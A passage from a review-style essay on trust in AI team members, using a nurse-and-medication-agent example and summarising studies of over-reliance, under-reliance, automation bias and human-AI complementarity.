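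The objection can be taken too far, because some volunteers care about getting the answer right even when nobody pays them, so they have a small stake in their pride. Money is also an imperfect substitute for the risks of a hospital ward, since losing a bonus affects only the participant. Nine of the reviewed studies simulated harm to other people, which is closer to a nurse's situation, but the participants knew that nobody would really be hurt. Experiments can show how people respond to small losses, but field studies are needed to find out whether they respond the same way to large ones.

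### Whose trust, and in whom

Most of these measures concern one person's trust in one AI. Of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, 81 studied individuals and two studied pairs. A team contains more relationships. A nurse, for example, may trust the agent, each of her colleagues and the team as a whole to different degrees.

A clinician may have little trust in an AI agent but a lot in the team, because she knows that a careful colleague reads every suggestion before it reaches a patient. If that colleague leaves, her trust in the team may fall sharply while her opinion of the agent stays the same. Or she may trust the agent but not the team, because she suspects that the night staff ignore it. In both cases, a researcher who asked only about the agent would misjudge her trust in the team.

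Team trust also has to be shared, so researchers need to ask several members and look at the spread of their answers as well as the average. Two nurses who rate their trust in the team at 7 and 1 have the same average as two who both answer 4, even though the first two disagree.

Few studies have done so. Ulfert and colleagues kept two experiments from their 186 search results, and each surveyed only one team member. One measured that person's trust in another member. The other asked about the team as a whole but did not define team trust. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a later review, found that researchers typically measure "team trust" by whether humans trust the agents, sometimes inferring that trust from people's satisfaction with the agents.

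It is hard to tell from a paper's vocabulary whether it studied a team. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work in full to establish who had worked with whom. Twenty-seven were about one person with one AI, and 14 of those described their outcomes in team terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination". One paper had endoscopists review videos of lesions with AI support, while another put doctors and nurses in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Only the second can provide evidence on how clinicians coordinate with one another around an AI.

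Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, which affects how a measure of trust should be interpreted. A nurse who accepts a suggestion shown only on her own screen is responding to the agent, but if the suggestion appears on a shared display and a senior doctor nods, she may be following the doctor.

Shi and colleagues deliberately chose papers that covered varied arrangements, so their counts do not show how common these problems are in the field. They also identified team terms by keyword and did not establish that each paper had measured the terms it mentioned. One pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in only 9 of 16 cases, and another pair in 7 of 15, before a lead researcher settled the differences. This low agreement weakens the audit, but it also suggests that many of the papers were unclear.

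Some questionnaires combine different levels of trust in one score. The *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* includes statements about whether the human team member is dependable and whether team communication and the physical environment are reliable. A low total could reflect doubts about any of these.

Researchers can measure trust in individual members separately from trust in the team. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an experiment on academic advising, participants in the AI conditions rated the human advisor, the AI assistant and the two together as a team. Separate ratings let researchers see whether an AI that catches an advisor's mistake gains trust while the advisor loses some. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) models how trust in the members relates to trust in the team, a relationship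 researchers miss if they substitute one for the other.

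## How misplaced trust turns into wrong team decisions

A nurse's trust in the medication agent affects patients mostly through the decisions on which she and the agent disagree. Suppose she must decide for each of 100 patients whether a prescribed drug is safe to give. She gives an initial answer, sees the agent's yes or no, and then gives a final answer. A panel of specialists later determines which answers were right.

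| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse right at first | 58 | 12 |
| Nurse wrong at first | 22 | 8 |

Alone, the nurse would be right about 70 patients and the agent about 80. They agree on 66 patients, and we can assume that she keeps the shared answer each time, including the eight times when it is wrong. The result then depends on the other 34. Let a be the share of the 22 cases in which she rightly switches to the agent's answer, and s the share of the 12 cases in which she rightly keeps her own. The number of correct final decisions is

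58 + 22a + 12s

Researchers speak of complementarity when people and AI together do better than either does alone. Here that means more than 80 correct decisions.

| How the nurse handles disagreements | a | s | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every suggestion | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects every suggestion | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Accepts most corrections, catches half the agent's errors | 0.9 | 0.5 | 83.8 |
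| Accepts half the corrections, catches most of the agent's errors | 0.5 | 0.9 | 79.8 |
| Always picks the right side | 1 | 1 | 92 |

Over-trust lowers s and under-trust lowers a. The nurses in the fourth and fifth rows misplace their trust to the same degree in opposite directions, but only the more trusting nurse outperforms the agent, because the agent offers 22 useful corrections and makes only 12 errors for the nurse to catch. If the agent were weaker than the nurse, the less trusting nurse would do better.

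The count treats all errors alike. If giving an unsafe drug does far more harm than withholding a safe one, a ward might prefer a nurse who gets fewer decisions right but rarely gives an unsafe drug. When several people check a decision, a and s describe the group as a whole, so if the nurse accepts a wrong suggestion and a pharmacist catches it, the team has still held firm.

### How much to trust, and when

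Suppose the nurse cannot tell the agent's good suggestions from its bad ones, and follows it in the same share p of disagreements whether it is right or wrong. Then a = p and s = 1 − p, and she gets 70 + 10p decisions right, which is between 70 and 80 however much she trusts the agent. To get more than 80 right, she has to recognise at least some of the cases when the agent is wrong.

Calibration in the usual sense does not tell a nurse which patients an agent is wrong about. Calibration error is the accuracy she expects minus the accuracy the agent has. If the agent is right about 80 patients in 100, she over-trusts it by 15 points when she expects 95 and under-trusts it by 20 when she expects 60. If she expects exactly 80, she is calibrated but still does not know which 20 patients the agent is wrong about.

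She also should not follow the agent only as often as it is right. The agent is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements, or 65 per cent. If she followed it in a random 65 per cent of them, she would get about 76.5 decisions right in total, fewer than if she always followed it.

The nurse needs to calibrate her trust case by case. When she and the agent disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so she should follow the agent whenever it is more likely than not to be right about that patient. Suppose 12 of the disagreements concern patients whose condition changed after the agent last received data, and the agent is right about only two of them. It is right about 20 of the other 22. If the nurse overrules the agent in the first group and follows it in the second, she gets 58 + 10 + 20 = 88 decisions right.

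*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the same two sources of loss. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compares that person's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. People can lose both by following the AI too often or too rarely and by failing to tell which recommendations to follow. Compared with perfect selection, the coin-tossing nurse loses five decisions in the first way and twelve in the second.

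### Measuring the two shares

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned both shares into measures. Relative AI reliance, which corresponds to a, is the fraction of cases with a wrong initial answer and correct advice in which the person ends up right. Relative self-reliance, which corresponds to s, is the fraction of cases with a correct initial answer and wrong advice in which the person stays right.

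Both measures leave out cases where the nurse and the AI already agreed. If those cases counted, a nurse who rejected every correction would still score 58 out of 80 for following correct advice.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Among those who saw only the verdict, a was 29.6 per cent and s was 71.9 per cent. They switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (100 minus s, or 28.1 per cent) as when it was right (29.6 per cent). This looks more like a general reluctance to change their answers than the ability to recognise wrong advice that the researchers infer from s. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad has a + s = 1, and here the sum is 1.01.

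A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Their a was higher, at 38.9 per cent, while their s was about the same, at 69.5 per cent, so the explanations seem to have helped people a little in telling good advice from bad. Average trust scores were almost identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference.

Schemmer and colleagues describe the first group's low a as under-reliance. That is accurate when each case is judged separately, but the low a is weaker evidence of under-trust. Their AI normally classified 86 per cent of reviews correctly, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it classified exactly half of them correctly. A low opinion of the AI was therefore about right for those reviews.

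They count reliance as appropriate if the person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. A poor AI makes this test easy to pass. The group with explanations averaged 56.3 per cent correct, compared with 53.9 per cent before the advice and 50 per cent for the AI. The group would pass on these averages, although it rejected most of the corrections it needed. Raees and Papangelis avoid this problem by treating appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

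### When the nurse and the agent make the same mistakes

A nurse who chooses well may still gain little if she and the agent tend to be wrong about the same patients. Suppose that on another ward the nurse is again right about 70 patients and the agent about 80, but they are both right about 68 and both wrong about 18. Only the agent is right about 12 patients, and only the nurse about two. Perfect selection would give 82 correct decisions, compared with 92 on the first ward. With a and s both at 0.8, the nurse would get 85.2 right on the first ward but 79.2 on the second, slightly fewer than the agent's 80.

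Appropriate reliance does not guarantee complementarity, in which a human and an AI together do better than either alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) looks for the additional conditions that would guarantee it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must correlate for complementarity to occur. Current models did not naturally meet these conditions on a range of real forecasting problems, and prompts meant to make the AI err on different cases from people had limited success.

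The ceiling of 92 applies only if the nurse picks between two finished answers. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, people and AI can also exchange information and reach a conclusion that neither started with. For example, the agent might mention a rare interaction that reminds the nurse of a herbal remedy the patient told her about, and together they might correct one of the eight decisions that both got wrong.

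### A model of shared evidence and trust

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model that covers both shared evidence and trust. A person and an AI each hold pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each piece has a positive value if it favours yes and a negative value if it favours no, and their sum gives the log-odds, a measure of how strongly the evidence as a whole favours yes. The model has four ingredients:

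- Capability is how informative someone's evidence is in total. Call it H for the person and M for the AI.
- Overlap (λ) is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
- Awareness (k) is how much of the overlap she recognises, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.
- Trust (t) is a multiplier on the AI's evidence. At 1 she applies no discount, below 1 she under-trusts the AI, and above 1 she over-trusts it.

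A person working alone is right with probability Φ(√(H/2)). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With the AI's help, she multiplies her own evidence by a weight u and the AI's by a weight w, and answers yes if the total is positive. Her accuracy is then Φ(r), where

r = (uH + wM) / √(2(u²H + w²M + 2uwλM))

The numerator is the average push towards the correct answer, and the denominator is how much the total varies from case to case. The last term under the root is the penalty for overlap, since shared evidence that happens to mislead will mislead the person and the AI together. Awareness and trust enter through the weights:

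u = (H − kλM) / (H − k²λ²M)

w = tH(1 − kλ) / (H − k²λ²M)

If she is unaware of the overlap, then u = 1 and w = t. She treats everything the AI tells her as new, which economists call correlation neglect, and only low trust limits the AI's influence.

Misplaced trust can produce a wrong decision when it leads someone to count the same evidence twice. For example, a nurse and an AI agent have both read a lab result, scored +1, that favours giving a drug. The nurse has also noticed a rash, scored −1.5. The drug is unsafe. Alone, the nurse reaches −0.5 and withholds it. The agent has only the lab result and reports +1. If she adds this report at full weight, she counts the lab result twice, reaches +0.5 and gives the drug. If she weights the report at 0.3, she reaches −0.2 and still withholds it.

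Double-counting can also cause harm when the human and the AI agree from the start. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release about the model, mentions a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. On the ward, a nurse who was unsure about one of the eight patients might have asked a doctor, but because the agent agrees with her, she no longer sees the need.

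### A case in which less trust is better

Alone, a person with capability 1 is right 76.0 per cent of the time, and an AI with capability 0.5 is right 69.1 per cent of the time. In this example, the overlap is 0.9, and the person is unaware of it.

| Weight on the AI's evidence | Accuracy with the AI's help |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the AI) | 76.0% |
| 0.18 | 76.1% |
| 0.5 | 75.9% |
| 1 | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.1% |

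If she gives the AI's input full weight, she is slightly less accurate than she would be alone. At half weight most of the loss disappears, and below 0.4 she does marginally better than alone. Her best weight is about 0.18, which makes her as accurate as a person who recognises the overlap perfectly. Some under-trust protects her here because it offsets her other mistake. She still counts the shared evidence twice, but gives it less weight the second time.

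Even ideal use of this AI would add only a tenth of a percentage point, which a ward could never detect. But the case shows that raising someone's trust to the supposedly correct level can make her decisions worse if she also misjudges how much of the advice is new to her.

A weight of 0.18 may not be under-trust. Kong and colleagues treat a weight of 1 as calibrated, but an AI that mostly repeats what the nurse already knows should have little influence on her, however accurate it is, so 0.18 could equally be the right weight. Their "trust" is also closer to reliance than to a willingness to be vulnerable, because they define it as a discount in behaviour, with no particular belief behind it, and infer it from people's answers.

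By comparing the person, the AI and the two together, Kong and colleagues divide all possible cases into three regions. For a person unaware of the overlap, the AI's help improves on her own accuracy only if M is greater than H(t + 2λ − 2)/t. With H = 1, an overlap of 0.9 and full weight, the regions are:

| Region | AI's capability | AI's accuracy alone | Most accurate option |
|---|---|---|---|
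| Impairment | below 0.8 | below 73.6% | the person alone |
| Complementarity | 0.8 to 1.07 | 73.6% to 76.8% | the person with the AI |
| Automation | above 1.07 | above 76.8% | the AI alone |

The middle band is narrow because the AI has so little to add. At an overlap of 0.5, impairment disappears, and the person with the AI remains the best option until the AI alone reaches about 81.6 per cent. Greater trust raises both borders, so the AI has to be better before its help stops doing harm and before it outperforms the person using it.

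In this model, a person who recognises the overlap and applies no discount never does worse than either party alone, so every shortfall comes from how people combine the evidence. Kong and colleagues suggest withholding the AI's answer in the impairment region, showing it in the complementarity region, and leaving the decision to the AI in the automation region. These recommendations make sense if only accuracy matters. To apply them, a hospital would also need to know the overlap between its nurses and its agent, which is much harder to measure than the accuracy of either.

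The WebWire release overstates the result. According to the release, a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect will do worse than either member would alone, and a more capable AI makes this worse. In the model, a person who ignores the overlap entirely can do worse than she or the AI would alone, but never worse than both. A more capable AI lowers her accuracy only up to a point. With an overlap of 0.9 and full weight, her accuracy falls to a low of 75.1 per cent when the AI's capability is about 0.29, then rises as the AI becomes more capable.

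### What people did with two chatbots

Kong and colleagues then applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, labelled only "AI Chatbot". Workers earned five dollars for taking part and ten cents for each correct answer. Some answered every question alone, then chatted with the AI and answered again. In this group, the AI's help led workers to correct 54 per cent of their wrong first answers and to replace 10 per cent of their right ones with wrong ones.

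Kong and colleagues used 2,199 of these before-and-after pairs, from 315 workers, in which the chatbot had recommended a definite option. Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2 per cent without help to 82.4 per cent with it, but the researchers estimate that workers gave the chatbot's evidence a weight of 0.285, little more than a quarter of the ideal.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
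| Workers with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule with calibrated trust | 87.7% | 78.1% |

Workers who used GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, which puts them in the automation region. For Llama, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The last row of the table estimates the gain from better calibration. Whenever a worker and the chatbot disagreed, Kong and colleagues replaced her final choice with the answer that was more likely to be right, given her stated confidence and the chatbot's record on that question. With GPT-4o, this rule chose the chatbot's answer in about 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the workers, and gained 2.6 points. With Llama it lost 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers had an advantage over the rule because they could read the chatbot's answer and judge its reasoning. This would help most with a weak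 chatbot, which makes more mistakes for them to notice.

Workers also responded to the two chatbots in much the same way. Kong and colleagues attribute about 93 per cent of the difference in gains to how often each chatbot was right, and found no sign that workers had adjusted to the one they were given. Each worker used only one chatbot, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Workers could give GPT-4o's advice a weight of only about a quarter and still follow it in 70 per cent of disagreements because of how Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the chatbot's evidence. They used its success rate over as many as 50 attempts at the same question. In 62 per cent of cases it was always right or always wrong, which they entered as log-odds of about plus or minus 5.3. Multiplied by the weight of 0.285, this is still about plus or minus 1.5. Workers who called themselves very confident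 were right 78.7 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.3, so even heavily discounted advice could outweigh a confident first answer. But the workers saw one conversation, not the repeated attempts, and had to guess how reliable the chatbot was. Part of what looks like severe under-trust may therefore be a lack of information.

The ChatBench data do not test whether under-trust can protect people. At a trust weight of 0.285, the model has an impairment region only where overlap exceeds about 0.86, and all the overlap estimates are below 0.5. These estimates are also uncertain, since one method gives more overlap for GPT-4o and the other for Llama. The two methods also disagree on workers' awareness, estimating it at 0.32 and 1. Their estimates of trust are more consistent, at 0.285 and 0.254.

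Some of the wrong answers had little to do with trust. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a worker got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, although GPT-4o always answered it correctly by itself. GPT-4o gave the worker the right answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 per cent and a wrong answer in 21 per cent. A main reason for the unclear and wrong answers was that workers had asked a different or incomplete question. Kong and colleagues kept only conversations with a definite recommendation, so their figures leave out many of these failures. If nurses did worse than their agent, a hospital might train them on trust when they needed a better way to tell the agent about the patient.

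Answering quiz questions for ten cents, as the crowdworkers did, is very different from working on a hospital ward, and Kong and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to medicine. Both chatbots also date from 2024. Today's best models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so people who hesitate to accept a model's answers would lose more, and people who accept every answer would lose less. However, a nurse has usually seen the patient and may know things that even a much better agent has no access to.

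### Better than the person, or better than both

The ChatBench workers did much better with GPT-4o than without it but still worse than GPT-4o alone, so their result counts as a success or a failure depending on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons for 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. That second comparison is the fair one if the AI could do the job by itself. The comparison with people alone is more relevant when the law or the hospital requires a nurse to decide.

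The shortfall occurred mainly where the AI performed better than people. In those experiments, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Where people performed better, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46. One group of experiments used the same design for three tasks (judging bird images, satellite images and hotel reviews), with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at each. People classified 81 per cent of bird images correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, less than the 73 per cent they would have achieved by always following it.

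Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. Simple arithmetic supports part of this hypothesis. If people cannot tell who is right when they disagree with the AI, their accuracy would end up between their own and the AI's. That could explain the hotel review result, but not the bird result, where people must have recognised many of the AI's mistakes.

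The newer evidence on generative AI looks similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Human-AI combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, although this could reflect other differences between the experiments.

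Neither analysis relates these results to how much people trusted the AI. Misplaced trust would produce such a shortfall, but so would badly worded questions. Many experiments also gave people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. Outside an experiment, a nurse who works with the same agent for months will find out about at least some of her mistakes.

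Recent studies find both over-reliance and under-reliance, and which does more harm varies with the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with an AI partner, people missed a chance to benefit from the AI in 3.9 per cent of cases and let it mislead them in 1.7 per cent. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. They gained more by following correct advice than they lost by following wrong advice, and generally did better than either people or the AI alone.

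In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the system was supposed to draw on human judgement for a set of 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had right. It brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had wrong, where people adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not.

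*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, the most relevant collection for hospitals, reviews 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task such as reading a scan. Few measured patient outcomes, so the studies can show that clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI's help, but seldom whether patients recovered sooner because of it.

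## Over-trust: accepting an AI member's errors

A nurse who over-trusts the medication agent accepts wrong suggestions that she could have caught. Her over-trust may also persist, because the less she checks the agent, the fewer of its errors she sees.

Suppose the agent gets 5 suggestions in 100 wrong, and at first the nurse checks every suggestion against the patient's chart. She then starts checking only one in five, because the agent has done well for a few weeks and its explanations are so well written. She will now find, on average, one error per 100 suggestions instead of five. If she assumes that the 80 she did not check were right, the agent's accuracy will seem to have risen from 95 to 99 per cent, which gives her a reason to check even less.

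She could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors she finds by the 20 suggestions she checked. That only partly helps, because small samples often contain no errors. An agent with a 5 per cent error rate will pass all 20 checks about 36 per cent of the time. If an update doubles the error rate after she has cut back to checking five suggestions in each batch of 100, she will find no errors in 59 per cent of batches. Some errors are discovered when a patient falls ill, but an elderly man on eight drugs can be dizzy for many reasons, and it may be that nobody suspects the agent.

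In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse", a term Lee and See later adopted. A narrower term, "complacency", means watching an automated system less closely as trust in it grows. Another, "automation bias", is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces automation bias to aviation research.

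### Errors of commission and omission

A nurse makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong suggestion, and an error of omission when she misses a problem because the agent did not flag it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of errors of commission involving electrocardiograms that software had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the misreading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent of cases. The article also cites a study in which wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

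Errors of omission are harder to study. An experimenter can plant a wrong diagnosis and count how many doctors accept it, but counting omissions requires knowing what the doctors would have noticed without the AI. Experiments on faulty advice therefore mostly measure errors of commission and probably miss part of the harm. Omission could easily be the more common error with an agent that works alone for long periods. If it reviews forty medication plans overnight and flags three when it should have flagged four, the nurse will look at those three but see no alert for the fourth.

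### After a run of good advice

Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when an AI with a good record starts making mistakes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that was supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

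| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. It is less clear how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed to these errors, because every radiologist saw them and there was no comparison group. The system was also simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 30 per cent of scans.

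### Fluent answers

Language models may make automation bias worse, because they can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no clinical study that tested it directly. Two sets of experiments from 2026 show how people respond to fluent wrong answers from chatbots, but neither compared fluent with clumsy wording.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, expecting the model to invent answers, and the model's answers were almost always wrong.

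In the first of their five experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it. Across all the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Some participants who could use the AI must therefore have given up correct answers they would have reached alone, as well as replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers.

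These figures are weak evidence of how accurate people are with AI in general, because the researchers chose the questions and the model to produce errors. Three stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. The experiments show what people do when an AI is wrong, but they don't establish how often that happens.

These participants also lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so their copying is weak evidence of trust. The later experiments are more informative because some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. This incentive made them ask the AI less often and, among participants with access to the AI, raised accuracy from 7–11 per cent to 14–17 per cent.

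However, participants with AI still rarely answered "I don't know". In the experiment that reminded participants of the payments before every question, those with AI declined 8 per cent of the questions, while those without it declined 41 per cent. If accuracy in this experiment was also measured as a share of all six questions, the average participant lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it.

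The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as suggestions might on a hospital ward. When money was at stake, participants who saw it declined to answer 7 per cent of the questions, while those without AI declined 39 per cent. This is over-trust only if participants answered more often because they trusted the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues do not know whether they did, or whether they found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one, or stopped noticing their own doubts because the AI's answer was fluent.

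### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) included a measure of trust. In their first experiment, at the University of Pennsylvania, 359 people attempted seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

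People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own.

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without a chatbot solved only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. The change in accuracy is a better guide. People with access to the chatbot were right 71.0 per cent of the time when it had the correct answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. Wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people ignored it, the loss on the others was about 27 points.

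The same figures imply that people were better off with this chatbot than without it. It was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it averaged about 51 per cent, some five points more than people working alone. They gained a lot from its correct answers and would have made many of its errors themselves. People can therefore accept most of an AI's errors and still do better than they would alone, provided that its errors resemble their own and do no more harm than its correct answers do good. A medication agent might meet neither condition, for example if it suggested a tenfold overdose that no nurse would have thought of.

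Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. Their confidence did not fall noticeably as the number of wrong answers they received went up. This fits the idea that errors do not reduce trust if nobody notices them, although people rated their confidence in their own answers, not their trust in the chatbot.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors. A trust score one standard deviation higher was associated with about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. This is more direct evidence about over-trust than an acceptance rate alone. But people filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led them to report more trust in it.

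In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, but still followed more than half of them. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the rewards and the feedback because the same participants received both.

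### Doctors given faulty advice

Medicine differs from film trivia and puzzles because physicians have expertise and professional duties. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

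Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half of the cases in that set contained errors, so the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, and about 70 per cent of physicians in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

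The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from the AI's errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point difference could come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from receiving bad advice. Another study, of 223 healthcare professionals in a simulated diagnostic task, did include a no-AI baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, incorrect recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

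### Whether a better AI makes people try less

If people check an AI less when it has a good record, improving the AI could make the final decisions worse. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications to identify candidates with strong mathematical ability. The candidates' real test scores showed which choices were right. Some recruiters had no AI. Others received recommendations that were about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent accurate, and knew in advance how accurate their AI was.

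Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent less time on each application and clicked on fewer details than those with the 75 per cent AI. They were also less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each interview decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the decisions alone. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the paper's tables that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the stronger one. They would have been right about 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the stronger AI. On these figures, recruiters who overruled the stronger AI were wrong more often than right, although the experiment is best known as a warning against following AI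 too readily.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Recruiters read descriptions of the AIs that differed in wording (one had performed "very well" and the other "well") as well as numbers, and either difference could have affected how hard they worked. Collins is more optimistic about the result on time and effort, the one relevant to complacency.

Dell'Acqua's explanation does not require over-trust. In his mathematical model, a person can either follow the AI or make an effort that guarantees the right answer. Suppose the effort costs her 8 per cent of the value of a correct decision. She then makes it only if the AI is wrong more than 8 per cent of the time. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she always makes the effort and gets every decision right. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, she always follows it, and 5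 per cent of her decisions are wrong.

She knows exactly how good the AI is in both cases, so her trust is calibrated. She is even better off after the improvement, because 95 correct decisions without effort are worth more to her than 100 with effort, which she values at 92. Her employer may disagree, since the errors affect it but her effort does not.

Dell'Acqua cites earlier work on video-game teams suggesting that people may also try less hard beside an AI because they mistrust it.

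### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, provide an example of how people check AI in everyday work. Many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of these requests.

A 97 per cent approval rate cannot show whether users read the requests, because careful readers would approve just as many if 97 per cent were harmless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they do not accept everything it proposes. But developers may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger.

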